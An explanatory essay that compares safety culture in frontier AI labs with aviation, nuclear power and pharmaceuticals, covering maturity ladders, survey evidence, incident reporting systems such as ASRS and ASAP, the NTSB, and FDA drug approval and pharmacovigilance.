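# Can safety culture in AI labs mature as fast as the technology, judged against aviation, pharmaceuticals and other regulated industries?

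## What is a mature safety culture, and can it be measured?

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as output, cost or a launch date. The term comes from nuclear power in the 1980s. Airlines, railways, oil companies and hospitals have since adopted it, because a single failure in any of these industries can kill people who had no say in the risk. Researchers now apply it to frontier labs, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best in existence.

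Airlines and drug companies took decades to build their safety arrangements, and many of their rules followed deaths. Frontier labs are trying to build similar ones within a few years, while competing hard and replacing their products every few months. Anyone judging whether they can do it in time needs to know what a mature safety culture looks like, and whether an observer can tell it from a good imitation.

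### Where the idea came from

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reviewed the accident and introduced the term "safety culture" in its report, INSAG-1. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) quotes the panel's conclusion that a "nuclear safety culture" must supplement formal procedures. The paper adds that American investigators had reached a similar view after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident without using the term, concluding that the main weaknesses of commercial reactors lay in management rather than hardware.

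The phrase "safety culture" had no settled meaning for five years, until the panel defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which the industry calls INSAG-4. In paraphrase, a safety culture exists where an organisation's character and the attitudes of its people ensure that safety problems get the attention their importance deserves, ahead of everything else. Attention should be proportionate, so a grave hazard deserves a shutdown but a trivial one does not. The IAEA has barely changed the definition since. Its 2016 version, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, mainly drops the restriction to nuclear plants.

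The panel expected every company to respond, "But this is what we do already". So it listed tangible signs of a good culture and added an appendix of questions for self-examination, asking that nobody use them as a yes/no checklist. It warned that good practices are not enough if staff carry them out mechanically.

RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, lists several definitions, including "a safety ethic", and says that none is universal. The most practical definition is in the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation—Report 2* (2024), written by an expert committee that advises the US Congress. It describes safety culture as, at its core, the priority that an organisation gives to safety. In a private firm that means priority over other goals, since the firm must also make money and an airline can be perfectly safe only by never flying.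 The committee also cites Paul O'Neill, who ran the aluminium company Alcoa from 1989 to 2000 with a remarkable record on both safety and profit. He disliked the word "priority" and said safety should be a prerequisite. He had a point, because a manager under pressure can always reorder a list of priorities.

### Culture, systems and compliance

Compliance means doing what the law requires. A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's formal arrangements for finding hazards, reducing risk, checking the results and assigning responsibility. If the law requires a manufacturer to keep a hazard log, the company complies by keeping one. Its SMS specifies who writes in the log, who reads it and by what date someone must act. Its culture determines whether an engineer records an inconvenient hazard the evening before a launch, and whether the company then delays the launch.

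A company can have plenty of rules and still have a weak safety culture. Boeing works under some of the most detailed safety regulation in manufacturing. Yet Flying's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture* reports that outside experts, in a review commissioned by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found "a disconnect" on safety oversight between Boeing's senior managers and its engineers. A safety system can also shape culture, and the National Academies committee thinks that the routine work of managing safety can teach an organisation habits it lacks.

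In 1997 the British psychologist James Reason divided safety culture into components, which the FAA's own thinking draws on. His aim was an "informed" culture, in which the people who run a dangerous operation know where its hazards lie. This requires a reporting culture, in which staff report errors and odd events unprompted. Staff will do that only in a just culture, which lets people report honest mistakes without punishment but still punishes reckless or deliberate acts. This protection matters because the person best placed to report a mistake is usually the one who made it, and one well-publicised sacking can stop a whole department from reporting. Reason added a learning culture, in which reports lead to changes, and a flexible culture, in which the organisation can drop a procedure that is itself causing errors.

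### The maturity ladder

Reporting matters most for near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. How a company responds to them is a fair guide to its maturity. The sociologist Ron Westrum described types of organisational culture in 1993, and the psychologist Patrick Hudson and colleagues later developed them into a five-level scale, which the National Academies committee adapted for aviation. The table below applies each level to one invented case, in which a mechanic inspects an airliner after an uneventful flight and finds that a bolt in the flight controls has no locking pin.

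| Rung | What the airline does about the missing pin |
|---|---|
| Pathological | The supervisor tells the mechanic to fit a pin and say nothing. The only worry is that the regulator might hear of it. |
| Reactive | Managers find out who forgot the pin, discipline that person and send round a memo. Nobody checks later whether the memo changed anything. |
| Bureaucratic | The mechanic files a form. A safety officer adds it to the quarterly count and puts a new line in the procedure. The mechanic hears nothing back. |
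| Proactive | Managers and mechanics ask why the pin was easy to miss, and find that the job straddles a change of shift. They rewrite the procedure together, check the other aircraft and tell everyone why. |
| Generative | Staff had already spotted the shift-change problem from smaller slips, and had moved the job. When a pin still goes missing, they ask which other jobs share the weakness, and senior managers want to know what else they have overlooked. |

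The difference between the bureaucratic and proactive rungs deserves the most attention because the two look alike from outside. Both airlines have forms, a safety officer and statistics, but only the proactive one has found out about the change of shift.

The National Academies committee does not treat the ladder of maturity stages as a predictive model. A large company has several cultures, which differ between professions and levels of seniority, so it may be at more than one stage at once. Firms also fall back to lower stages after a change of leadership or through complacency, and the top stage "may be more aspirational than common". The committee also discusses new entrants to aviation, and frontier labs are in the same position. The deep assumptions that make a start-up good at developing products may be the opposite of those it needs to win certification, and nobody should expect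 such a firm to begin at the proactive stage. The committee would have the FAA require a new firm to show a sound safety plan before it tests, and let it expand only as its safety record warrants.

A safety culture can become less mature through normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described it in a 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 when a rubber seal failed in the cold. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching below the rockets' design temperature, but pressures at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from controlling the decision. The IET's *Safety culture*, a guide for engineers, describes an everyday version in which staff know of a hazard but ignore it because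 it is "custom and practice" or because raising it would probably lead to nothing.

### Do the measurements predict anything?

Assessors draw on surveys, interviews, focus groups, site visits and records such as the number of incident reports. Surveys are the most common method because they are cheap and yield numbers. They measure safety climate, which is how employees perceive their organisation's safety policies and practices at a given moment. Culture, as the organisational theorist Edgar Schein defines it, lies deeper, in assumptions so familiar that neither staff nor leaders can readily put them into words, so a questionnaire has trouble capturing them. The National Academies committee therefore values a survey chiefly for the conversations it starts, and careful assessors do not rely on one alone. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture*, for example, also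 used focus groups and interviews with managers. Surveys can also fail to detect differences between groups. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, a study from Brookhaven National Laboratory, found that a scale for "safety culture" did not distinguish between groups of staff at one plant who should have differed.

The broadest test in a single dangerous industry comes from American nuclear plants. In the summer of 2010, Morrow and colleagues, who worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, surveyed staff at 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the country. They invited 6,333 people, chosen at random within each site, and got 2,876 usable responses. Respondents rated 110 statements on a seven-point scale, for example that nuclear safety takes priority over production goals. After collecting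 the responses, the researchers dropped 50 statements that they judged confusing, repetitive or weakly related to the rest. They then compared each site's average score on the remaining 60 with eleven measures of its performance in the same year and the following year.

In the selected results below, a negative correlation means that sites with better scores had fewer problems. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means a perfect inverse one.

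| Measure of performance | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −.37 | −.27 |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −.21 (not significant) | −.36 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −.27 | −.45 |
| Rate of events due to human error | −.36 | −.22 (not significant) |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −.11 (not significant) | −.31 |
| Rate of accidents to staff | .01 (not significant) | −.25 (not significant) |

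Of the 22 comparisons with the overall score, 13 were statistically significant, and all 13 pointed the expected way. This is real but modest evidence of a link, since the significant correlations correspond to only 7 to 21% of the variation between sites. Some of the eleven measures are also findings by inspectors, who may have shared the staff's impression of a site. The score had no significant link with the staff accident rate in either year, although accident rates are among the most common safety measures companies use. Morrow and colleagues do not claim that culture caused the differences, and they know of no score that separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one.

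One of their minor findings should worry anyone planning to survey an AI lab. Nearly everyone believes in their own commitment, so statements about the respondent's own duty, such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had almost no relationship with how the plant performed. Questions about how colleagues and managers behave were far more informative.

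A poor safety climate may lead to injuries, but staff also learn from injuries what sort of place they work in. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) pooled earlier studies according to which came first. Where injuries came first, they correlated with the group's later climate at −.29 (10 results, combined sample 251). Where the climate survey came first, it correlated with later injuries at −.24 (11 results, combined sample 448). The paper concludes that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries. But the samples are small and the confidence intervals overlap for most of their length, so it is safer to say that both directions show up and that nobody can yet tell which is stronger.

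Even so, the reverse direction matters a good deal, because if past injuries shape how staff answer, a survey taken after a period with few injuries partly reflects that period. A company that has never had a serious accident will then tend to rate its safety climate too highly. Beus and colleagues also found that the link between survey results and later injuries was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Employees' views of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries more reliably than any other component of climate.

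Later writers have sometimes overstated what this evidence shows. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019), for example, cite both studies to support the claim that safety performance improves as safety culture improves. Both teams compared better-rated workplaces with worse-rated ones, but neither measured what happens when a culture improves.

### A regulator examines itself

In December 2020 Congress ordered the FAA's Office of Aviation Safety, which certifies aircraft and oversees airlines, to assess its own safety culture every year. The results, which the National Academies committee reviewed, show that even a willing and experienced organisation is slow to learn how to assess itself.

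The office's first survey, in September 2022, used a general questionnaire on organisational style, with 13 extra questions about safety. Thirty per cent of staff replied. They described the office as more "passive/defensive" than its senior managers wanted. But some found the questions long and hard to connect with their work, and the committee thought it was a large leap from such answers to conclusions about safety. For the second survey, in late 2023, the office's researchers wrote new questions based on ten traits of safety culture from the IAEA, including leaders' conduct, freedom to raise concerns and a questioning attitude. To save time, each person received 20 of the more than 80 questions. The response rate rose to 37%, compared with the 70% or more that the NRC gets when it surveys its own staff.

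Officials read the 2023 answers as evidence of a strong just culture and a strong reporting culture, with weaker results for explaining decisions and sharing lessons. They may be right, but 63% of staff did not answer, and people who are afraid to speak up may well be afraid to fill in even an anonymous survey. The committee also said it lacked evidence that the most senior managers were taking part in the assessment or acting on it. Even a high response rate does not guarantee good results. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017), published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on reactor safety, cites repeated surveys in which an "unacceptably high" share of the NRC's own employees feared reprisals.

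Judging another organisation's safety culture is harder still. In 2020 the US transport department's inspector general criticised the FAA for giving its inspectors no guidance on how to evaluate an airline's safety culture. The Office of Aviation Safety considered full assessments, with workshops and interviews, but decided they would need too many people and too much specialist skill for routine use. It settled for prompts that remind inspectors to note worrying behaviour. The committee doubts that the office has the expertise to go much further, and suggests that it monitor how well a company's SMS works in practice: whether audits happen on time, whether managers fix the problems found, and whether front-line staff hear back. These questions are narrower than asking what the culture is like, and an outsider has some chance of answering them.

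### Why more incident reports can be good news

Incident records can mislead, even though they look more objective than opinions, because the number of reports depends both on how many things go wrong and on how many of those people report. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that employees leave up to two thirds of workplace injuries unreported, for fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. Suppose a factory has 90 injuries one year, of which staff report 30. If injuries fall to 70 the next year, but staff have come to trust the system and report 60 of them, the official count doubles even though the factory has become safer.

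A rising count of reports is therefore ambiguous, and a company that rewards managers for a falling count gives them a reason to discourage reporting. The severity of the incidents helps to show why the count rose. If staff are reporting more because they trust the system, the increase should be in near misses and small errors, while deaths and wrecks, which nobody can hide, stay level or decline. Where the reports go also matters. In the reactor study, sites where staff saw less of a questioning attitude around them had more complaints to the regulator, both in the same year (correlation −.41) and in the next (−.48). Morrow and colleagues suggest that workers who take a concern outside may have lost confidence that anyone inside will deal with it. So an increase in reports to the regulator is usually a bad sign, although an increase in reports to the company's own safety office can be a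 healthy one.

### Paper, practice, results

Kroll and colleagues warn AI developers against trying to create a safety culture by copying its visible traces. Citing the sociologist Susan Silbey, they say engineers tend to treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. In their view, culture only makes certain acts possible, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one. The overruling holds only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. They mention experiments in which appointed devil's advocates had little effect when the rest of the team regarded the dissent as an exercise. Kroll and colleagues are critics of mainstream AI safety research and reject much of its concern with future catastrophe, but one can accept their warning without sharing that view. They also note that some kinds of team training improve safety substantially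 by helping crews get past rank. A lab can quickly copy an airline's reporting form, but not the years in which pilots filled it in and kept their jobs.

It therefore helps to judge maturity at three levels. Paper means written policies, job titles and published commitments. Practice means systems that work in use, so that people report problems, someone acts on the reports, and launches are occasionally delayed. Results means measured safety. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, even in aviation. The National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*, from November 2026, concludes that the FAA and the US Army had not adequately identified and addressed long-standing weaknesses in how they controlled hazards around Washington's Reagan National Airport before a midair collision there in January 2025. Some of the hazards remain.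 The FAA's culture surveys had covered only one of its offices, so they could hardly have provided a warning.

Results matter most, but they are the hardest level to interpret when disasters are rare. Suppose a lab has released 20 models without a catastrophe, and each release carried the same independent risk. At the usual 95% confidence, that record rules out only a risk above about 14% per release, and airline passengers would not accept a risk anywhere near that high. Until there is much more experience, most of the evidence about a lab has to come from its practices, and near misses are the most informative part of that evidence.

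A safety culture matures fast enough if it is mature before the hazard it has to manage arrives. Hazards will arrive at different dates, so a lab that needs five years to mature would be in time for one ten years off but too late for one two years off. What is known about the pace of cultural change is not encouraging. The National Academies committee judges that no large organisation changes its safety culture quickly, and thinks even a yearly survey is too frequent to pick up any shift. The NRC surveys its staff every three to five years. AI systems change faster. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor's conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. A lab that released a new model every four months would release nine to fifteen of them between two surveys at the NRC's interval.

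## How do aviation and pharmaceuticals manage safety?

An airliner and a new medicine both need government approval before the public can use them. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares aviation and pharmaceuticals with nuclear energy and food, and finds the same basic approach in all four industries. A government agency decides how much risk is acceptable, the developer has to show that its product meets the standard, and inspectors keep checking afterwards.

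Aviation and pharmaceuticals manage safety differently, mainly because they discover dangers in different ways. A pilot who lines up with the wrong runway often realises it within seconds and can report it, but a patient who has a heart attack cannot know whether a tablet caused it, and usually neither can the doctor. Airlines therefore rely heavily on staff to report their own mistakes, while drug companies rely on controlled experiments that they must complete before they can sell a drug.

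### How an airline runs a safety management system

The international rules for an SMS come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Its framework has four components, divided into twelve elements. The latest amendment, set out in ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), extends the framework to certified heliports and to companies that fly remotely piloted aircraft across borders. It became effective on 4 November 2025 and applies from 26 November 2026. ICAO's standards bind governments rather than airlines, and a government that does not meet one must notify ICAO of the difference. The United States applies the same four components through Part 5 of its aviation regulations, published in eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015).

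Suppose an airline wants to start flying to an airport in a narrow mountain valley. The first component, safety policy, already sets out the airline's safety objectives, how staff should report a hazard and what conduct will get them disciplined. The second, safety risk management, begins before the first flight. Staff describe the planned operation, list its hazards (high ground, sudden wind, an unfamiliar approach) and estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from each. They choose controls, such as simulator training and a wind limit, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before putting those controls into use.

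Once flights begin, the airline tests whether the controls work through the third component, safety assurance. It monitors and audits its operations, investigates incidents and reads reports from staff. If pilots keep arriving too fast despite the simulator training, the control has failed and the airline must repeat the risk assessment. The fourth component, safety promotion, is the training and communication that teaches everyone else what the airline found. Under Part 5, a company must also assess risk whenever it introduces a new system, revises an old one or writes a new operating procedure, without waiting for an annual review.

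Every company under Part 5 must name an accountable executive. This person has the final say over the operation and controls its money and staff, so a company cannot give the title to a safety manager who has to ask someone else for a budget. The executive signs the safety policy, regularly reviews safety performance and must order action when it falls short. ICAO allows the executive to delegate tasks but not accountability. The company must also specify which levels of management may accept a risk, so that after an accident there is a known person to ask why the risk looked tolerable.

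Airlines already have to comply with Part 5. Existing charter operators, air-tour companies and the main aircraft manufacturers have until 28 May 2027. The requirements are lighter for smaller businesses. For example, a pilot who runs a one-person company doesn't need to set up a confidential reporting system.

Requiring a safety management system (SMS) is easier than requiring a given level of safety. ICAO used to ask each government to establish an "acceptable level of safety performance" for its aviation system. Even with aviation's long accident record, governments found it hard to turn "safe enough" into a figure for a whole country, and the 2025 amendment replaced the idea with more basic requirements for managing performance.

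### Permission to fly

Before a new airliner carries passengers in the United States, the FAA has to approve its design (a type certificate), the factory that builds it (a production certificate) and the individual aircraft (an airworthiness certificate). The airline needs its own certificate, and the pilots need licences. ICAO requires governments to check all these people and organisations before they begin work and to keep inspecting them afterwards.

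Under FAA guidance for large aircraft, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable", meaning about one in a billion per flight hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers can't test for this rate directly and instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance of losing both in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. If the systems aren't independent, for example because one leaking pipe can disable both, the true risk may be thousands of times higher. Much of the work of certification is therefore looking for such shared causes.

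### Reporting a mistake without losing a licence

A pilot who mishears an instruction has a good reason not to report it, because the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts that the FAA recognised people would not trust a reporting system run by their own enforcer. The FAA therefore funds NASA to run one. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, after a fatal crash at a spot where another airline's crew had narrowly avoided crashing six weeks earlier.

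Anyone may file a report, including mechanics, cabin crew and air traffic controllers. According to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. They may call the reporter to clarify a detail. They then remove everything that could identify the people involved and return the strip of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt. NASA destroys the original, and the most useful reports go into a public database. The analysts are experienced in aviation, and NASA ASRS bars them from continuing to work for the FAA or an airline.

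The protection has limits, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will waive the fine or suspension on four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot lacked competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of a violation in the previous five years.
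- The pilot can prove that he or she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she should have become aware of it.

NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA can also pursue a violation it learns about from another source, such as a controller, although the waiver may still spare the pilot the penalty. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took charge of it. That record probably matters as much as the waiver, since a single leak could undo it.

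When a report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. In 2023 it sent one about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but agreed that the painted "X" on a stretch of pavement was hard to see in bad weather. It said it would paint a larger "X" closer to the runway edge so that crews would not mistake the pavement for a route in use. NASA cannot order an airport to make such a change.

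NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of more than 2.3 million reports and more than 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 the system received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 246 reports. Reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical stages of a flight. However, they are a poor guide to how often problems occur, because reporting is voluntary. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 53% of the February reports and mechanics sent 3%, but this gap may reflect who is in the habit of reporting, or who has a licence at risk, more than where mistakes happen.

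Many airlines also run their own reporting schemes under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), each report goes to a committee of three: a company manager, an employee representative (usually from the union) and an FAA inspector. They try to agree on whether to accept the report and what to do about it. If they cannot agree about a possible violation, the inspector decides.

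Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee who sent it. The employee may have to retrain, and loses this protection if they refuse. The committee rejects reports of reckless or intentional violations and reports involving the "Big Five": crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. The company may use only Big Five reports to discipline the employee, although it can still act on what it learns independently.

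ASAP reports are not anonymous, but this allows faster fixes because committee members can change a checklist or a training course themselves. For faults in the company's own systems, the committee can only recommend a fix. The company may decline, but the reason must be recorded in the programme's database. Any party may leave the scheme at any time, so it lasts only while managers, staff and the regulator all find it worthwhile.

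A fall in reports to these schemes can mean that fewer incidents happened or that people reported fewer of them, as with any count of incidents. In 2025 a programme for charter operators received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events, fewer than the year before. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* describes the fall as an encouraging sign that safety measures are working, but the foundation also plans to watch for "reporting fatigue".

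### An investigator that cannot punish

When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates to establish the probable cause and recommend how to prevent a repeat. It has about 400 staff and, as Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?* explains, cannot write rules or issue fines. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because an accident may expose failings in the department that regulates the industry. For example, after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in January 2024, the board named ineffective oversight by the department's Federal Aviation Administration as a contributing cause.

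The board's lack of power to punish has advantages. Witnesses have less to fear from it than from a prosecutor, and its investigators have no earlier decisions of their own to defend. But the board has to rely on persuasion. Federal agencies must respond to its recommendations within 90 days, according to PolicyRisk, but they may refuse. According to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, recipients carried out 82% of closed recommendations, out of more than 13,000 across all forms of transport. This is a high rate for nonbinding advice, though it does not show how long each recommendation took to carry out or how much the remaining 18% mattered.

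The NTSB can also issue recommendations before it finishes an investigation. After the January 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport, it issued urgent recommendations on helicopter routes within 37 days, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. Its full findings came a year after the crash, with 50 recommendations, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026). The NTSB then told Congress that it could not support a bill meant to implement those recommendations, because the bill omitted part of what the board had requested on collision-warning equipment.

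A near miss at San Francisco shows how an event in a cockpit can change a procedure. One night in July 2017, the crew of an Air Canada jet mistook a taxiway, where airliners were waiting to take off, for the runway beside it. They did not realise the parallel runway was closed, so the lights were not what they expected. AVweb's *NTSB Finds Lessons In Near-Disaster At SFO* lists fatigue and confusing information from the FAA and the airline among the causes. The jet came down to about 60 feet before it climbed away, and nobody was hurt.

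After an Air Canada near miss at San Francisco airport, the pilots were slow to tell their superiors. By the time they did, the aircraft had flown again and the cockpit voice recorder had recorded over the incident, according to CHAT News Today's *Final report released on Air Canada near miss at San Francisco airport*. The NTSB investigated anyway, as it may for a serious incident without casualties. Long before the board finished, the FAA had changed its night landing procedures at San Francisco so that pilots no longer lined up by eye when the neighbouring runway was closed.

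The NTSB's recommendations went beyond one airport. AirlineRatings' *NTSB calls for better pilot briefings after Air Canada near disaster* describes proposals for a cockpit system that warns pilots who are not aligned with a runway, a clearer signal for closed runways, and ground radar that alerts controllers to a plane approaching a taxiway. The local fix was quick, but the general ones required new equipment and regulators' agreement. The weakest step was the first one, reporting. Aviation is a well-established industry with protected reporting, yet the best evidence was lost because two people delayed telling anyone.

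### Proof before sale

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States first sends its laboratory and animal results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. It must then wait 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial. An ethics committee also has to approve the plan.

Human trials normally go through three phases. In phase 1, about 20 to 80 people take the drug so that researchers can see how the body handles it and which doses cause side effects. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it so that researchers can find out whether it seems to work and at what dose. Phase 3 usually involves several hundred to several thousand patients. In a typical phase 3 trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a dummy pill, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which.

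Random assignment can reveal harm that no individual doctor would notice. Suppose 30 of 2,000 patients on a drug have heart attacks, against 15 of 2,000 on a placebo. Each doctor might see one case or none, and heart attacks are common anyway. Across the whole trial, however, a difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in forty. A committee of independent experts often reviews the results as they come in and can advise the company to stop the trial early.

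The company then applies for approval. FDA reviewers examine the trial data, the proposed label and the manufacturing process, and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. A standard review of a new drug takes ten months from the date the agency accepts the application, and a priority review takes six. After approval, the company needs the FDA's agreement before it can make a major change to the manufacturing process.

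Drug trials miss rare reactions. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people. If a million people later take the drug, up to about a thousand could have a reaction that nobody saw in the trials. Trials also tend to leave out very old patients, pregnant women and people with several illnesses. Approval is therefore a judgement about what the company has shown so far, and the search for harm continues after the drug goes on sale.

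### Who can stop a bad batch

Approval covers a medicine made in a particular way. Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally binding rules for making, testing and recording medicines, is meant to ensure that every later batch matches. GMP governs the whole process, from staff training and equipment cleaning to the signature on each step, because testing the finished product is not enough. Many tests destroy the sample, so manufacturers can use them on only part of a batch. If 10 vials in a batch of 10,000 are contaminated and a technician tests 20 at random, the chance of picking a contaminated one is about 2%.

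US rules require every drug factory to have a quality unit that reviews production records and has the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished batches. If a batch shows an unexplained discrepancy, the factory must investigate, even if it has already shipped the batch, and must check other batches that might share the fault. In the European Union, a named "qualified person" must certify each batch before release. On paper, at least, a production manager with an order to fill cannot overrule the quality unit or the qualified person.

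A drug company can break American law even if its product turns out to be fine, because the law treats any drug made in breach of good manufacturing practice (GMP) as "adulterated". Regulators can therefore act on a process failure before it causes harm, much as an airline can act on a near miss.

GMP sets the minimum for a factory, and a guideline called ICH Q10 describes the management system around it. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards, adopted it in 2008. It covers a product's whole life, from development through the transfer to a factory and commercial production to the end of sales. Its system has four elements:

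- monitoring of how well the process runs and how good the product is
- corrective and preventive action, meaning that the company removes the cause of a failure that has happened, or of one that might
- control of changes, so that someone assesses each one before it takes effect and checks the result
- regular review by management

Q10 holds senior management ultimately responsible for the quality system. Nearly all of it serves the same purpose as risk management and assurance in an airline's SMS. However, Q10 is guidance rather than law. FDA inspectors enforce the GMP regulations, which a company can meet without adopting every part of Q10.

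### Reactions and deadlines

Drug companies must report harm by deadlines set in law, whereas pilots can choose whether to report to ASRS. The deadlines depend on whether a reaction is serious and whether it is unexpected. A reaction is serious if it kills the patient, threatens their life, causes or prolongs a hospital stay, causes disability or a birth defect, or requires treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. It is unexpected if the drug's label, or the equivalent document for a trial, does not list it in that form or at that severity. The main US deadlines are as follows.

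| What has happened | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Serious event during a trial, whatever the suspected cause | Trial doctor to company | Immediately |
| Unexpected reaction during a trial that is fatal or life-threatening, with reason to suspect the drug | Company to FDA | 7 calendar days |
| Other serious and unexpected reaction during a trial, with reason to suspect the drug | Company to FDA and all the trial's doctors | 15 calendar days |
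| Serious and unexpected event after approval, even if nobody blames the drug | Company to FDA | 15 calendar days |
| Other events after approval | Company to FDA | Periodic reports, quarterly for three years and then yearly |

In the United States, drug companies must report suspected adverse reactions to the FDA. Doctors and patients can report them to the FDA or the manufacturer, but are usually not required to. Most reactions are never reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

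Analysts look for patterns in the reports they receive. One common method compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a given reaction with the share for all other drugs. If 20 of 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver failure (2%), against 5,000 of 1,000,000 reports about other drugs (0.5%), the ratio is 4. Analysts often treat a ratio of 2 or more, with at least three cases, as worth investigating. A high ratio does not prove that the drug causes liver failure, since a news story about a drug can prompt a rush of reports. Nor does it show how often the drug causes it, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

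One suspected reaction that proved real involved natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug sold as Tysabri. The FDA approved it in November 2004 on about one year of results from two trials planned to last two years. In February 2005 its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, learned that two patients in one of the trials appeared to have progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection that mostly strikes people with weakened immune systems. One of them had died. The seven-day deadline applies to fatal, unexpected reactions like this one. On 28 February the companies suspended sales and stopped giving the drug in trials.

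Doctors then re-examined about 3,000 people who had taken natalizumab in trials. They found one more case, a patient with Crohn's disease who had died in 2003, apparently of a brain tumour. The first fatal case had therefore occurred before the drug was approved, and no one had recognised it. The review put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months of treatment. Many patients still wanted the drug, and in June 2006 the FDA allowed it back with a boxed warning, the strongest kind, and a safety programme. The programme restricts the drug to registered prescribers and patients, and requires regular checks of the patients for signs of the infection.

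The system responded within weeks of recognising the problem but took more than a year to recognise the first case. The time limit for reporting an event starts only once someone has connected it with the drug, or at least noticed that it is strange.

Most drug safety problems lead only to a new warning on the label. A company can add a warning on its own, provided it informs the FDA at the same time. Since 2007, the FDA has also been able to order a company to add one.

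### Inspections, warning letters and recalls

FDA inspectors visit drug factories in the United States and abroad. At the end of a visit, they give the company a list, called a Form 483, of any objectionable conditions they saw, and the company normally replies within 15 working days. If the problems are serious and the reply is weak, the agency may send a warning letter. Customers and investors read these letters, which the FDA publishes. The agency can also withhold approval of new products from the factory until the company fixes the faults. It can block imports, or ask a court to seize products or stop production.

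The FDA can request a recall of most medicines but cannot order one. Companies nearly always agree, because they would otherwise face seizure of the product, a public warning and many lawsuits. The agency grades each recall by risk, and Class I covers products that could reasonably be expected to cause serious harm or death.

Under American case law, a court can also convict an executive of a misdemeanour for a violation they had the authority to prevent, even without proof that they knew about it. Prosecutors rarely use this power, but it gives managers a reason to find out what is happening in their factories.

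### The two industries side by side

| Function | Aviation | Pharmaceuticals |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before use | Certificates for the design, factory, aircraft and airline; licences for pilots | Permission to start human trials; approval for a stated use after trials; inspection of factories |
| Hazard finding | Risk assessment before each significant change; monitoring of flights; audits | Laboratory and animal tests; controlled trials; monitoring of production; statistical analysis of reports after sale |
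| Incident reporting | Voluntary reports by staff, with protection from penalties; compulsory notice of accidents | Compulsory reports by companies within 7 or 15 days; mostly voluntary reports by doctors and patients |
| Independent investigation | NTSB, separate from the regulator | No standing equivalent; the company and the FDA investigate, sometimes with outside advisers |
| Named responsibility | Accountable executive with control of money and staff | Quality unit with power to reject a batch; qualified person in the EU; senior management under Q10 |
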